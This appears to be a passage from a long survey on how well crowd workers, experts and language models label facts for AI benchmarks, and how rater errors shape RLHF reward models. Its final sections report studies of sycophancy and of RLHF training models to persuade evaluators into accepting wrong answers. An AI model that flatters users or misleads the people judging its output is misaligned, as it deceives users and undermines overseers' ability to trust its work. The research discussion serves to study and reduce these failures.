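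Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) got a less encouraging result in *Moderating with the Mob*. They asked professional fact-checkers, and ordinary Americans recruited through a survey firm, to judge 135 popular articles from low-quality news sources within 72 hours of publication. They treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as correct. According to an article by the team in Tech Policy Press, crowds using simple voting matched that verdict less than 63 per cent of the time, compared with 72.8 per cent for a single fact-checker judged against the others. Crowds with high political knowledge reached 64 per cent.

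Of the machine-learning methods that took the crowd's answers as input, the best two beat simple voting and reached 68 per cent, against a professional benchmark of 69.4 per cent for the same articles. Most of the methods the team tried were no better than simple voting, so the best two may have been partly lucky.

The two teams gave their crowds different work:

| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
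|---|---|---|
| Articles | Flagged by Facebook, from mainstream and low-quality sources | Popular, from low-quality sources only |
| Age of articles | Often months or years | Under 72 hours |
| What the crowd saw | Headline and opening sentence | Full article |
| Main measure | Correlation with fact-checkers' average rating | Share of verdicts matching fact-checkers' most common one |

The measure explains only part of the difference. When Allen and colleagues turned their crowd's ratings into true-or-not verdicts, a crowd of 26 was right on 74 per cent of the articles the fact-checkers disagreed about and 83 per cent of those they agreed on, both still well above 63. The articles and their age probably account for much of the rest. Godel's team says it found in unpublished work that people judge mainstream news better than news from low-quality sources. A false story is also harder to recognise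 before anyone has debunked it. No experiment varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed.

On a fair comparison, both crowds fall somewhat short of one professional, so the results are closer than they first appear. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) also conclude that crowds are valuable but can't replace professional fact-checkers, in *Community moderation and the new epistemology of fact checking on social media*.

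A poor platform or a tiring task can make a crowd seem much less accurate than it could be. In *Crowdsourced Fact-checking*, La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues (2024) reworked two studies in which the combined judgments of ten MTurk workers were right only 57 and 58 per cent of the time when classifying statements as true or false. Workers in those studies had to give 99 ratings and complete several questionnaires. For the new version, the researchers recruited 200 people on Prolific, shortened the task, split it into steps and used more recent political statements. The combined judgments matched PolitiFact's verdicts 82 per cent of the time. The researchers made all these changes at once and say they weren't trying to find out which helped most.

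Individual Prolific workers agreed little with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22), but their average rating agreed well with the experts (0.68), as one would expect if many of their errors were independent. Agreement with the experts levelled off at eight to ten workers per statement. Democrats, Republicans and independents were each less accurate than the whole crowd, which the researchers take as evidence that diversity helps. But only 22 per cent of the workers were Republicans, or about two per statement, so that group's lower accuracy may be partly due to having fewer ratings to combine.

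### From headlines to model answers

None of these crowds judged text written by a language model. Allen and colleagues excluded articles with no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, so their workers nearly always had a specific claim to judge. A chatbot's answer may contain dozens of claims, and if only one is false, such as a date in the fourth paragraph, every rater may miss it.

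Headlines also contain clues to their accuracy that a chatbot's answers lack. Naming the publisher slightly improved the crowd's agreement with fact-checkers, and many of the headlines were implausible. A chatbot's answer has no publisher for raters to distrust, and its true and false sentences share the same fluent style.

The fresh articles in Godel's study are closer to a chatbot's answers, because the crowd read the whole text and there was often no fact-check to find. They still differ, since publishers of fake news write to deceive, while many of a chatbot's errors are accidental and easy to look up. The positive result probably applies best to single claims taken out of an answer and shown with evidence. Until someone tests crowds on whole answers, it is safer to assume they will do worse than they did on headlines.

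### Adding raters only where they disagree

With a fixed number of raters, easy claims get as many judgments as hard ones. An adaptive scheme starts with two raters and adds more only if they disagree. For example, a researcher might add two raters after each tie, up to a total of six, and toss a coin if they are still tied. If the raters are independent and each is right 80 per cent of the time, this scheme uses an average of 2.8 judgments per claim and is right 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with 89.6 per cent for a fixed panel of three.

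If all raters are wrong together on 10 per cent of claims, the first two will agree on each of those claims, and the scheme will accept their wrong answer without collecting more judgments. Its accuracy falls to 88.3 per cent.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, used a scheme of this kind to build TRIVIA+, a benchmark for programs that detect when a model's answer goes beyond its source. It has 3,224 answers from three language models, with source texts averaging 9,300 characters. The raters were 18 fluent English speakers, not an open crowd, and the researchers trained them in two rounds and audited their work. The process went as follows:

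1. Two annotators labelled each sentence of an answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned in the source, or supplementary (such as a remark that makes no claim relevant to the question).
2. If they disagreed, two more annotators labelled it. If there was still no label with three votes out of four, another two did.
3. After about a third of the data, the researchers used Dawid–Skene to identify several weak annotators and removed them. Three of the remaining annotators then labelled each item in the rest.
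4. The majority decided each sentence's label, and the strict rule described earlier, under which one bad sentence fails the whole text, decided the answer's.

After training, individual annotators were right about 77 per cent of the time, and pairs that agreed were right 89 per cent of the time. If the only choices were faithful and unfaithful, and errors were independent, pairs that agreed would have been right 92 per cent of the time. The shortfall suggests that some sentences misled both annotators. Assuming the same two choices, the 77 and 89 per cent figures imply that two annotators agreed on a wrong label for about 8 per cent of sentences. The extra votes in step 2 could not correct those errors, because they were collected only when annotators disagreed.

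Removing weak annotators carries the risk described earlier, since Dawid–Skene estimates each annotator's accuracy from their agreement with the others. Training and auditing everyone first makes it less likely that the majority were careless. Still, chance-corrected agreement was only 0.46 on items with three votes, even though the annotators had trained for the task and could complete it from the source text.

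The strict rule compounds the annotators' errors as well as the model's. If annotators wrongly marked 5 per cent of supported sentences as unsupported, about 14 per cent of fully supported three-sentence answers would be labelled unfaithful.

Chen and colleagues also tested how label errors affect a detector's score by making 15 per cent of the test labels wrong in different ways. One detector, a language model told to check answers against the source, matched 74.9 per cent of the original labels. It scored 66.4 per cent when the errors were random, close to the 67.4 per cent that the two-answer formula given earlier predicts. When the wrong labels came from annotators who had disagreed with the final label, it scored 70.7 or 72.4 per cent, depending on how the researchers chose those annotators.

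Realistic label errors lowered the detector's score less than random ones did. The researchers suspect this is because people dissent mostly on hard cases, where the detector is also often wrong, so some of its mistakes match the new labels and count as correct. Another detector led by 0.8 points on the original labels but fell behind on all three kinds of damaged label, though a lead that small could easily have been due to chance.

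### Keeping the disagreement

Some researchers think that merging votes into one label throws away the most useful part of the data. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) argues that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative" and most closely related to agreement and consensus. It proposes using the spread of a crowd's answers to gauge the range of reasonable interpretations. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, criticises statistical methods that treat raters as noisy sensors and their differences of perspective as error. Many of its examples, such as hate speech and whether a street feels safe to women, have no single answer that everyone should give.

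Dumitrache and colleagues provide the main experimental support. Their CrowdTruth method gives each possible answer a score between 0 and 1, based on how many workers chose it and how the other votes were spread. In one example, ten workers described a sound in their own words. Five wrote "animal", three "dog barking", two "walking", and one each "echo" and "loud". The score for "animal" is

5 / √(5² + 3² + 2² + 1² + 1²) = 0.79

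and "dog barking" gets 0.47. A majority vote would keep "animal" and discard "dog barking", even though both could be right.

The researchers compared methods on four tasks using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed answers and wrong ones.

| Task | Majority vote | CrowdTruth | Best cut-off for CrowdTruth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sentence state a given medical relation? | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.6 |
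| Which news event is a tweet about? | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.4 |
| Which words in a sentence describe events? | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| What words describe a sound? | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.1 |

CrowdTruth's gains over majority voting were very large where workers could give many acceptable answers, and small where they chose from a fixed list. The comparison favours CrowdTruth because the researchers chose the cut-off that gave it the best result on each task, but used a fixed cut-off for majority voting. On the medical task, the advantage almost disappeared when the researchers used only medical students' labels as ground truth.

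Even in the medical task, raters judged what a sentence means, not whether the drug it mentions works. Crowd agreement is good evidence about meaning, because words mean what people use them to mean. It is much weaker evidence about a drug's effects, which don't depend on what anyone believes. In an earlier example, 70 per cent of both parties' supporters accepted a medical myth. A benchmark that gave credit in proportion to those votes would award 0.7 points to a model that repeated the myth and 0.3 to one that rejected it.

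A split vote on a factual claim is still worth investigating. The wording may be ambiguous or the sources may conflict, but the vote count alone won't show which.

It makes sense to keep the full distribution of votes as the reference when the question is about interpretation or preference. For a checkable fact, the reference should be a single answer backed by evidence, with the votes published beside it. Chen and colleagues plan to release their sentence-level labels so that others can try different ways of combining them. Releasing every vote, with an anonymous ID for each rater, would also let researchers look for groups of raters who make the same mistakes.

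## Checking labels a second time with models and experts

If no rater notices an error, a better method of combining their votes won't reveal it. A second check can, but it involves two jobs. The first is to search the text for possible errors. The second is adjudication, in which a person who can see the competing answers or the evidence decides which label stands.

### Why finding errors is harder than ruling on them

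A rater searching for errors has to check every part of a chatbot's answer equally carefully, even though most of it is usually correct and the error may be one date or dose in a long paragraph. An adjudicator gets a single passage, a reason to doubt it and often a source to check it against.

For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,913 claims from chatbot answers in Japanese. Three professional annotators looked for evidence on each claim in up to ten web pages, for about $7.50 per claim. Two other annotators then judged 50 of the claims with the relevant passage already picked out, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94 per cent of them. That is good agreement on how to judge a claim against a given passage, but the check wouldn't reveal a better passage that the first annotators had overlooked.

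A majority vote discards any error that only one rater noticed. It makes more sense to have an adjudicator check that rater's objection than to let the other raters outvote it.

### What a single pass missed in medical answers

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) measured how much a single pass of annotation misses. Their dataset, MDHJudgments, has 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. For 140 of the answers, they used a prompt designed to make the chatbot include a factual error. The first-pass annotators were six AI researchers, six students in medical training and eight medical professionals, all employees or collaborators rather than an open crowd. They judged each answer section by section, where a section was usually a paragraph or list item.

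At least two annotators judged each of 1,741 sections that contained claims. Pairs of annotators agreed about 85 per cent of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.15, because most of the agreement was on sections that both annotators passed. On average, an annotator marked an error in about 8 per cent of sections. There were only six sections in which every reader marked an error.

The researchers then had GPT-5 search the sections for errors, and sent 834 sections to adjudicators:

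- 402 on which the first-pass annotators had disagreed
- 389 that only GPT-5 had flagged
- 35 where the prompt should have produced an error but nobody had found one
- 8 that annotators had flagged and GPT-5 had not

Two groups recruited through Prolific adjudicated every section. One was 21 medical experts from Prolific's pool of general practitioners, who earned $130 an hour and relied on what they knew. The other was 156 people who had passed Prolific's fact-checking test, earned about $30 an hour and had to find a source. The fact-checkers found errors in 596 sections and the medical experts in 692, or about a third of all the sections with claims. A typical annotator had marked 8 per cent of those sections.

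In 96 per cent of disagreements between a first-pass annotator and a medical adjudicator, the annotator had passed the section and the adjudicator had found an error. The figure was 93 per cent for disagreements with fact-checkers. This is partly because of how the sections were selected, since somebody had already flagged nearly all of them and somebody else had passed them.

| Who searched | Errors found, by medical adjudicators' labels | Errors found, by fact-checkers' labels | Flags matching medical adjudicators' labels |
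|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 37% | 35% | 90% |
| Students | 22% | 23% | 89% |
| Medical professionals | 12% | 11% | 80% |
| GPT-5, original run | 71% | 80% | 90% |
| GPT-5, new runs | 67% | 74% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, new runs | 59% | 65% | 83% |

The medical professionals found the fewest errors. The comparison is imperfect because the groups read different sections, but the researchers and students had to look up at least one source per answer, while the professionals could rely on memory. GPT-5's original run has an advantage because adjudicators ruled on its flags. The new runs are a fairer comparison, and they still found far more errors than any group of people. All the figures are probably too high because they don't account for errors that nobody flagged.

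The choice of reference labels could have reversed the verdict on GPT-5. If Cecil and Freedman had kept only the sections on which all first-pass annotators agreed, just 2 per cent of GPT-5's flags would have counted as correct.

### How far to trust the adjudicators

Two medical experts adjudicated each of 114 sections. They agreed on 81 per cent, but alpha was 0.05, which is hardly better than chance. Two fact-checkers agreed on 67 per cent of 203 sections, with an alpha of about 0.15. Nearly everything in the pool was a suspected error, and alpha can be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates. These figures show that a single adjudicator's ruling on a disputed section is weak evidence, but the pool had too many disputed cases to estimate how often adjudicators would agree on an ordinary sample.

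The instructions probably raised the error count as well. Medical adjudicators first gave their own opinion, and marked an error in 65 per cent of cases. They then saw the comments from the annotators or GPT-5. Those who hadn't marked an error were asked to assume the comments were correct and judge the section again. This added another 20 percentage points, so nearly a quarter of the adjudicators' error rulings came after that instruction.

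The adjudicators also applied a broader definition of error. First-pass annotators were told they didn't have to verify references, while medical adjudicators were told to count a reference to a non-existent publication as a minor error. Some of the errors the annotators "missed" were therefore ones they hadn't been asked to find.

Neither problem accounts for the main result. Before seeing any comments, the medical adjudicators judged 35 per cent of cases to contain an error that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding. The same search found unmarked errors in MedExpert, an existing set of medical answers.

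### Experts who audit a model's challenges

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked whether specialists are more accurate when they rule on a model's objections than when they label claims alone. They recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as control theory and public health. Each student wrote research questions, picked three of the resulting AI-written reports, and judged about 40 sentences from each. The researchers hid 143 claims whose accuracy they already knew among the sentences. They had planted an error in 120 of these claims, for instance by swapping two citations or by changing a rate of one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300.

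Working alone, the specialists were right on 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims. They then checked their labels through a procedure called Audit-then-Score:

1. A model researches each claim and gives a verdict with its reasons.
2. If the verdict differs from the current label, the model submits its evidence as a challenge.
3. The specialist compares the challenge with the case for the current label and decides which is better supported.
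4. Accepted challenges change the labels, and only then do the researchers score the model against them.

Accuracy rose to 80.4 per cent after the first audit, 85.3 after the second and 90.9 after the third. The paper's "four rounds" include the one without a model. The helper also improved each time, from a general search program running on GPT-4.1 to a purpose-built fact-checker running on GPT-5.

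The published percentages for the first audit convert to these counts:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Specialist right at first** | 64 claims, all still right afterwards | 23 claims, 4 changed to wrong |
| **Specialist wrong at first** | 40 claims, 32 corrected | 16 claims, none corrected |

The model alone was right on 104 of the 143 claims, or 73 per cent. The audited labels were more accurate than either the model's labels or the specialists' own, so the specialists weren't simply copying the model. But every correction was on a claim that the model had got right. No group in the study rechecked its labels without a model, so we can't tell how much a second look alone would have helped.

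Better AI assistants probably explain much of the later improvement. The GPT-5 version agreed with 87 per cent of the finished benchmark's labels, though its output had contributed to them. By the third audit, a researcher might have got nearly the same accuracy from the model alone.

The high share of false test claims is a bigger limitation. Since 120 of the 143 were false, someone who rejected everything would have scored 84 per cent, far above the unaided specialists. At first the specialists got 87 claims right, so they caught between 64 and 87 of the planted errors. After the third audit they got 130 right, so they caught at least 107. The audits clearly helped them find planted errors, but with that final score they could still have wrongly rejected up to 13 of the 23 true claims. Such false alarms would matter much more among the report sentences that the researchers hadn't altered,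 because only 27 per cent of those were unsupported.

The three audits together took less time than the first pass, 35 per cent of the specialists' total, because fewer claims were in dispute each round. Auditing a random half of the disputes would have given a final accuracy of 85.3 per cent instead of 90.9.

### The case for replacing raters with models

Since models find errors that people miss, a researcher might prefer to use models alone. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli made an influential version of this argument in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), which suggested that ChatGPT might already be a better choice than MTurk. However, their tasks involved classifying tweets and news articles, not checking facts.

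Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) extended the argument to facts in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Their program, SAFE, splits an answer into single facts, searches Google for each one and uses a language model to judge whether the results support it. SAFE agreed with human labels on 72 per cent of facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. The human labels came from freelancers who had checked biographies against Wikipedia for FActScore, while SAFE could search the whole web, so it had better evidence as well as a different judge. Even if every label on which SAFE and the humans agreed was right, SAFE's accuracy would have been about 93 per cent.

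That result doesn't hold for harder claims. On the DeepFact benchmark, SAFE running on GPT-4.1 was 55.9 per cent accurate, less than the roughly 59 per cent it would have scored by calling every claim supported. SAFE reads short search results, but the evidence for a research claim is often spread through a whole paper. Huang and colleagues' fact-checker reads full documents and scored 83.4 per cent with the same model.

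Other recent results are mixed. Niwa and colleagues tested six models as fact-checkers, and all six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supplementary claims. *The RAT* (2026), a paper on evaluating systems that answer from retrieved documents, found that GPT-4o mini passed too many bad answers when used as a judge. Large numbers of the model's labels couldn't replace even a modest number of human labels. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), which studied evaluative language, recommends checking whether a model beats trained non-experts on every new task.

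The most direct comparison on faithfulness comes from TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared how GPT-4o and NIST-trained assessors judged whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence. A separate person then judged 537 of their disagreements from scratch, and agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the assessor about a third of the time.

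This suggests that GPT-4o was the better judge, but much of the disagreement was over the boundaries between levels of support. GPT-4o labelled about half of these cases "partial support", the assessors labelled 47 per cent "no support", and the third person labelled 50 per cent "full support". A second model, Llama 3.1, agreed with GPT-4o much more than the third person did (a kappa of 0.60 compared with 0.29 on the claims from the main condition). But the two models may agree because they share the same tendencies, so their agreement is weak evidence that GPT-4o's labels were right.

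### What "better than crowd workers" means

When a model is reported to beat crowd workers, it matched a chosen set of reference labels more often than a particular group of workers did. Those workers may have been badly screened or given worse evidence than the model, and some may have used chatbots themselves. The result is weak evidence of how the model compares with trained raters, or with a crowd whose answers are combined well.

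It also doesn't show that the model judge's mistakes are harmless. Even if most of its labels are right, they can favour a tested model that makes the same errors, as copied labels can. Less accurate raters could give a fairer ranking if their errors are unrelated to any model's.

Researchers usually validate model judges by showing that their scores correlate with human scores. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, raise the more basic objection that the human scores may not measure what they are supposed to. The paper looks at three studies that validated model judges against SummEval, the summary ratings described earlier. One study gave its judge no definition of fluency, and another made up its own. The studies used scales such as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, although the human raters had used 1 to 5. A correlation between such scores doesn't show that the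 judge and the raters were assessing the same quality. The paper also cites evidence that model judges apply a different definition of a criterion from the one in their instructions, and mix up qualities such as fluency and relevance.

Model judges are also sensitive to information that shouldn't matter. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five models compared two summaries written by the same language model. When the researchers labelled one summary as a language model's and the other as an older system's, between 29 and 51 per cent of the judges' probability moved to the verdict the label favoured. Hiding an answer's source is therefore as important with model judges as with people.

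These objections apply most strongly when a model decides the final label. They matter less when it only flags possible errors for an adjudicator to check, because a false alarm then takes a few minutes to review and doesn't change the label.

### What happens when raters see the model's answer

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which is called anchoring. This is a problem for the obvious way to combine people and models, which is to show raters the model's label and let them correct it.

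*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 410 Prolific workers. In the main part, workers matched 200 quotations from community discussions about COVID-19 to a list of themes, with five workers per quotation. When workers had no help, the majority chose 40 per cent of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. When they could see GPT-4's suggestions, the figure rose to between 81 and 87 per cent. Seeing the suggestions did not make workers faster, although they also had to answer a question about how useful the suggestions were.

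GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 against labels that workers made unaided to 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the workers had seen Llama's suggestions instead. Choosing themes is partly a matter of opinion, so many of the suggestions may have been reasonable, and the effect could be smaller when workers judge facts.

The TREC comparison suggests the same for a more factual task. Assessors gave the same label as GPT-4o 56 per cent of the time when they worked from scratch, and 72 per cent when they could see its label. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, rose from about 0.33 to 0.57. The two conditions covered different topics, so this wasn't a controlled test, and some of the extra agreement may have come from GPT-4o being right. But labels that assessors gave after seeing GPT-4o's labels are not an independent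 test of GPT-4o.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied which errors people miss. They had 2,784 Prolific workers check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as an AI's output but had prepared them by hand. Workers caught 82 per cent of figures with altered digits and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that they could not recognise without understanding the task's rules.

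Workers rejected fewer suggested figures when they had to type in the right one each time. Workers with favourable views of AI missed more errors, and a bonus for accuracy made no difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that people rely too much on automated suggestions. However, the rule-based errors may just have been hard to spot. Every worker saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the missed errors workers would have caught without one.

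The DeepFact specialists resisted bad advice better than Beck's workers did. Of the 23 claims that they had judged correctly and the model got wrong, they changed their answers on only four. Their expertise may have helped, but unlike Beck's workers, they had also committed to an answer before seeing the model's.

### A workable procedure

No study has tested all of the following steps together, but each one addresses a weakness in the studies above.

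First, at least two raters label each claim without seeing a model's answer or each other's labels. The researcher saves these labels permanently because they are the only ones no model has influenced.

**2. A model can search for missed errors.** Its instructions should favour flagging too many possible errors over too few. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) did this for a set of summaries. People reviewed the model's suggestions, and the number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. Two models from different companies will probably find more errors than one model would, and neither should be a model that the benchmark will test. Any rater's objection should also be checked as a possible error.

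**3. Adjudication with evidence, but without names.** The adjudicator reads the claim and the sources and records a verdict before seeing the arguments on each side. The adjudicator isn't told which arguments came from a person and which from a model. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models know their own limits, used a similar order. Its auditor labelled 420 items with the automated scores hidden, then reviewed the disagreements in a separate pass.

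Mixing in some unflagged claims stops adjudicators from assuming that everything they see is wrong. They should also be free to reject an objection, which was harder for the medical experts because they were told to assume that comments were correct. A second adjudicator should judge at least a sample of the claims, and any the two can't agree on should go in a separate "unsettled" group. The second adjudicator must know the subject well, because in DeepFact's pilot, annotators from a slightly different field often deferred to the first annotator, which raised agreement without improving the labels.

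**4. It helps to audit a random sample of undisputed labels.** In the first DeepFact audit, the specialist and the model were both right on 64 test claims and both wrong on 16. If they gave the same wrong answer each time, a fifth of the labels they agreed on were wrong. The test claims were unusually tricky, but checking only disputed labels would have missed those errors.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 claims are undisputed, and an audit of 100 of them finds three wrong labels. That implies about 21 wrong labels among the 700, although the true number could plausibly be from about 4 to 60. Even if the audit found none, there could still be about 20. Auditors also miss some wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image benchmarks, tested its annotator on images with known answers. The annotator missed 29 per cent of wrong labels but never rejected a right one. If the auditor of the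 claims had the same error rates, the estimate would rise from 21 to about 30.

**5. Researchers should publish the labels in numbered versions.** Each label should include the evidence, the reason for the ruling and the date for which the label holds. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46 per cent of their questions could change over time. When a label changes, researchers should rescore every model's saved answers, because scores from different versions aren't comparable.

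New models will raise objections that nobody has adjudicated. In the medical study, about 90 per cent of GPT-5's original flags matched the medical adjudicators' labels, compared with 82 per cent of its flags in new runs, and some of the difference may come from correct flags that no adjudicator had seen. Adjudicating a new model's objections before scoring it removes this disadvantage, but over many versions it can also shift the labels towards the models' own judgments. Huang and colleagues plan for experts to re-audit their benchmark whenever accumulated updates have changed more than 5 per cent of its verdicts.

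## How faulty judgments enter preference data

Wrong labels in preference data change the model itself, while those in a benchmark distort its score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns from the scores of a reward model trained on this data. If raters often choose false answers because they sound better, the language model learns to write more answers like them.

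### From choices to a reward

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each answer has a number, its reward, and the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B depends only on the gap *d* between their rewards:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

A gap of zero gives 50 per cent, and a gap of 1.39 gives 80 per cent. Running the formula backwards gives the gap from the share of choices *p* that A wins:

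*d* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Training adjusts the reward model until the differences between the rewards it gives to answers best fit the recorded choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. It adds that the rewards have no fixed zero, so a high reward for an answer means that raters would probably choose it over another, not that it is true.

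Suppose raters prefer a true answer to a false one 80 per cent of the time, but 20 per cent of the labels are flipped at random. The true answer then wins

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

of the recorded comparisons, and the reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The true answer still scores higher, and it would at any rate of random flipping below 50 per cent.

Shared errors can reverse the gap. Suppose raters can't check 40 per cent of the pairs, and always pick the confident wrong answer there. On the other 60 per cent they choose correctly three times out of four. The true answer wins only

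0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45

of the comparisons, so its reward is 0.20 lower than the false answer's. With raters this accurate on the pairs they can check, the reversal happens once more than a third of the pairs are uncheckable. If the reward model can tell the two kinds of pair apart, perhaps by topic, it will reward true answers on easy topics and false ones on hard topics.

RLHF can turn a small reward gap into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), where β sets the strength of the training, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model starts out giving the true and false answers equally often and β is 10, a reward gap of 0.20 in favour of the false answer multiplies its odds by 7.4. The model then gives the false answer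 88 per cent of the time, although raters chose it only 55 per cent of the time. In the example with random flips, the same training would lead the model to give the true answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' inconsistency in two preference datasets leaned in a particular direction rather than being purely random. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. That figure may not carry over from judgments about harm to judgments about facts.

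### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how much factual errors affect overall quality ratings. Prolific workers checked 900 texts, most of them written by models, for ten kinds of error. Other Prolific workers rated the same texts from 1 to 5 for quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

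In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write cautiously or assertively. The researchers themselves labelled 300 examples for each type of error and compared their labels with the workers'. Workers missed factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Ratings of quality and assertiveness correlated at 0.68.

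These workers were paying attention. In the first experiment, they gave the lower rating to an answer written for a different question more than 97 per cent of the time, so attention checks would have screened out almost none of them. The researchers acknowledge that their labels aren't an unbiased standard, and the models date from 2023. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the concern about confident wording to languages other than English.

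### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowd workers' choices between pairs of answers. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model used those features to predict the workers' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. However, no feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and being more truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

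Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. Crowd workers without internet access chose between an answer that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually chose the correction, but less often for misconceptions that Anthropic's Claude 2 had rated more plausible.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the false answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The test was severe because the researchers had selected each false answer as the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. Using the reward model to choose ordinary answers, or to train a model to produce them, increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

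*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Meta, October 2026) repeated the analysis of preference data on three datasets, separating claims that deserved agreement from those that didn't. A language model graded how agreeable each answer was. The gap in this table is how often the chosen answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
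|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears on claims where the user was right, which weakens the case that people simply like flattery. The large gap on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is more worrying. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when people judge answers to their own prompts, as Chatbot Arena visitors do. The table is consistent with this conjecture but can't confirm it, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

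Reward models still favour agreement on many individual questions. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer, and had a language model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The researchers also generated several ordinary replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the rest.

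### How reward models exaggerate raters' habits

A reward model can score a feature more favourably than the raters did. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The reward models' rankings differed from the majority judgment on 39.4 per cent of all pairs, and on more than half of those for jargon and for vagueness.

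The training data partly explains this. Raters had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one of the two used it, and the answer with a list 65.5 per cent of the time when only one had a list. A reward model can easily detect jargon and lists, but a rater's reason for preferring an answer may not be visible in the text. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices, compared with +0.36 with a reward model's choices. Raters who are nearly indifferent to jargon can therefore still train a model to use it.

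Random errors weaken a reward model's preference for truth relative to style if they affect judgments of fact more than judgments of style. If a model adds 1.39 to an answer's score for being true and 1.00 for being long, a short true answer scores 0.39 higher than a long false one. Flipping 20 per cent of the judgments about truth reduces the reward for truth to 0.75, so the long false answer scores 0.25 higher. Random flips can't make a reward model favour falsehood in itself, but they can reduce the reward for truth below the reward for length.

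### Evaluators who run out of time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's judgments of its output. They hired 35 experienced readers through Upwork and ten student programmers. The readers saw a model argue for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

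Training the models raised human approval of their output by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved its accuracy. The table shows how often people accepted wrong output.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

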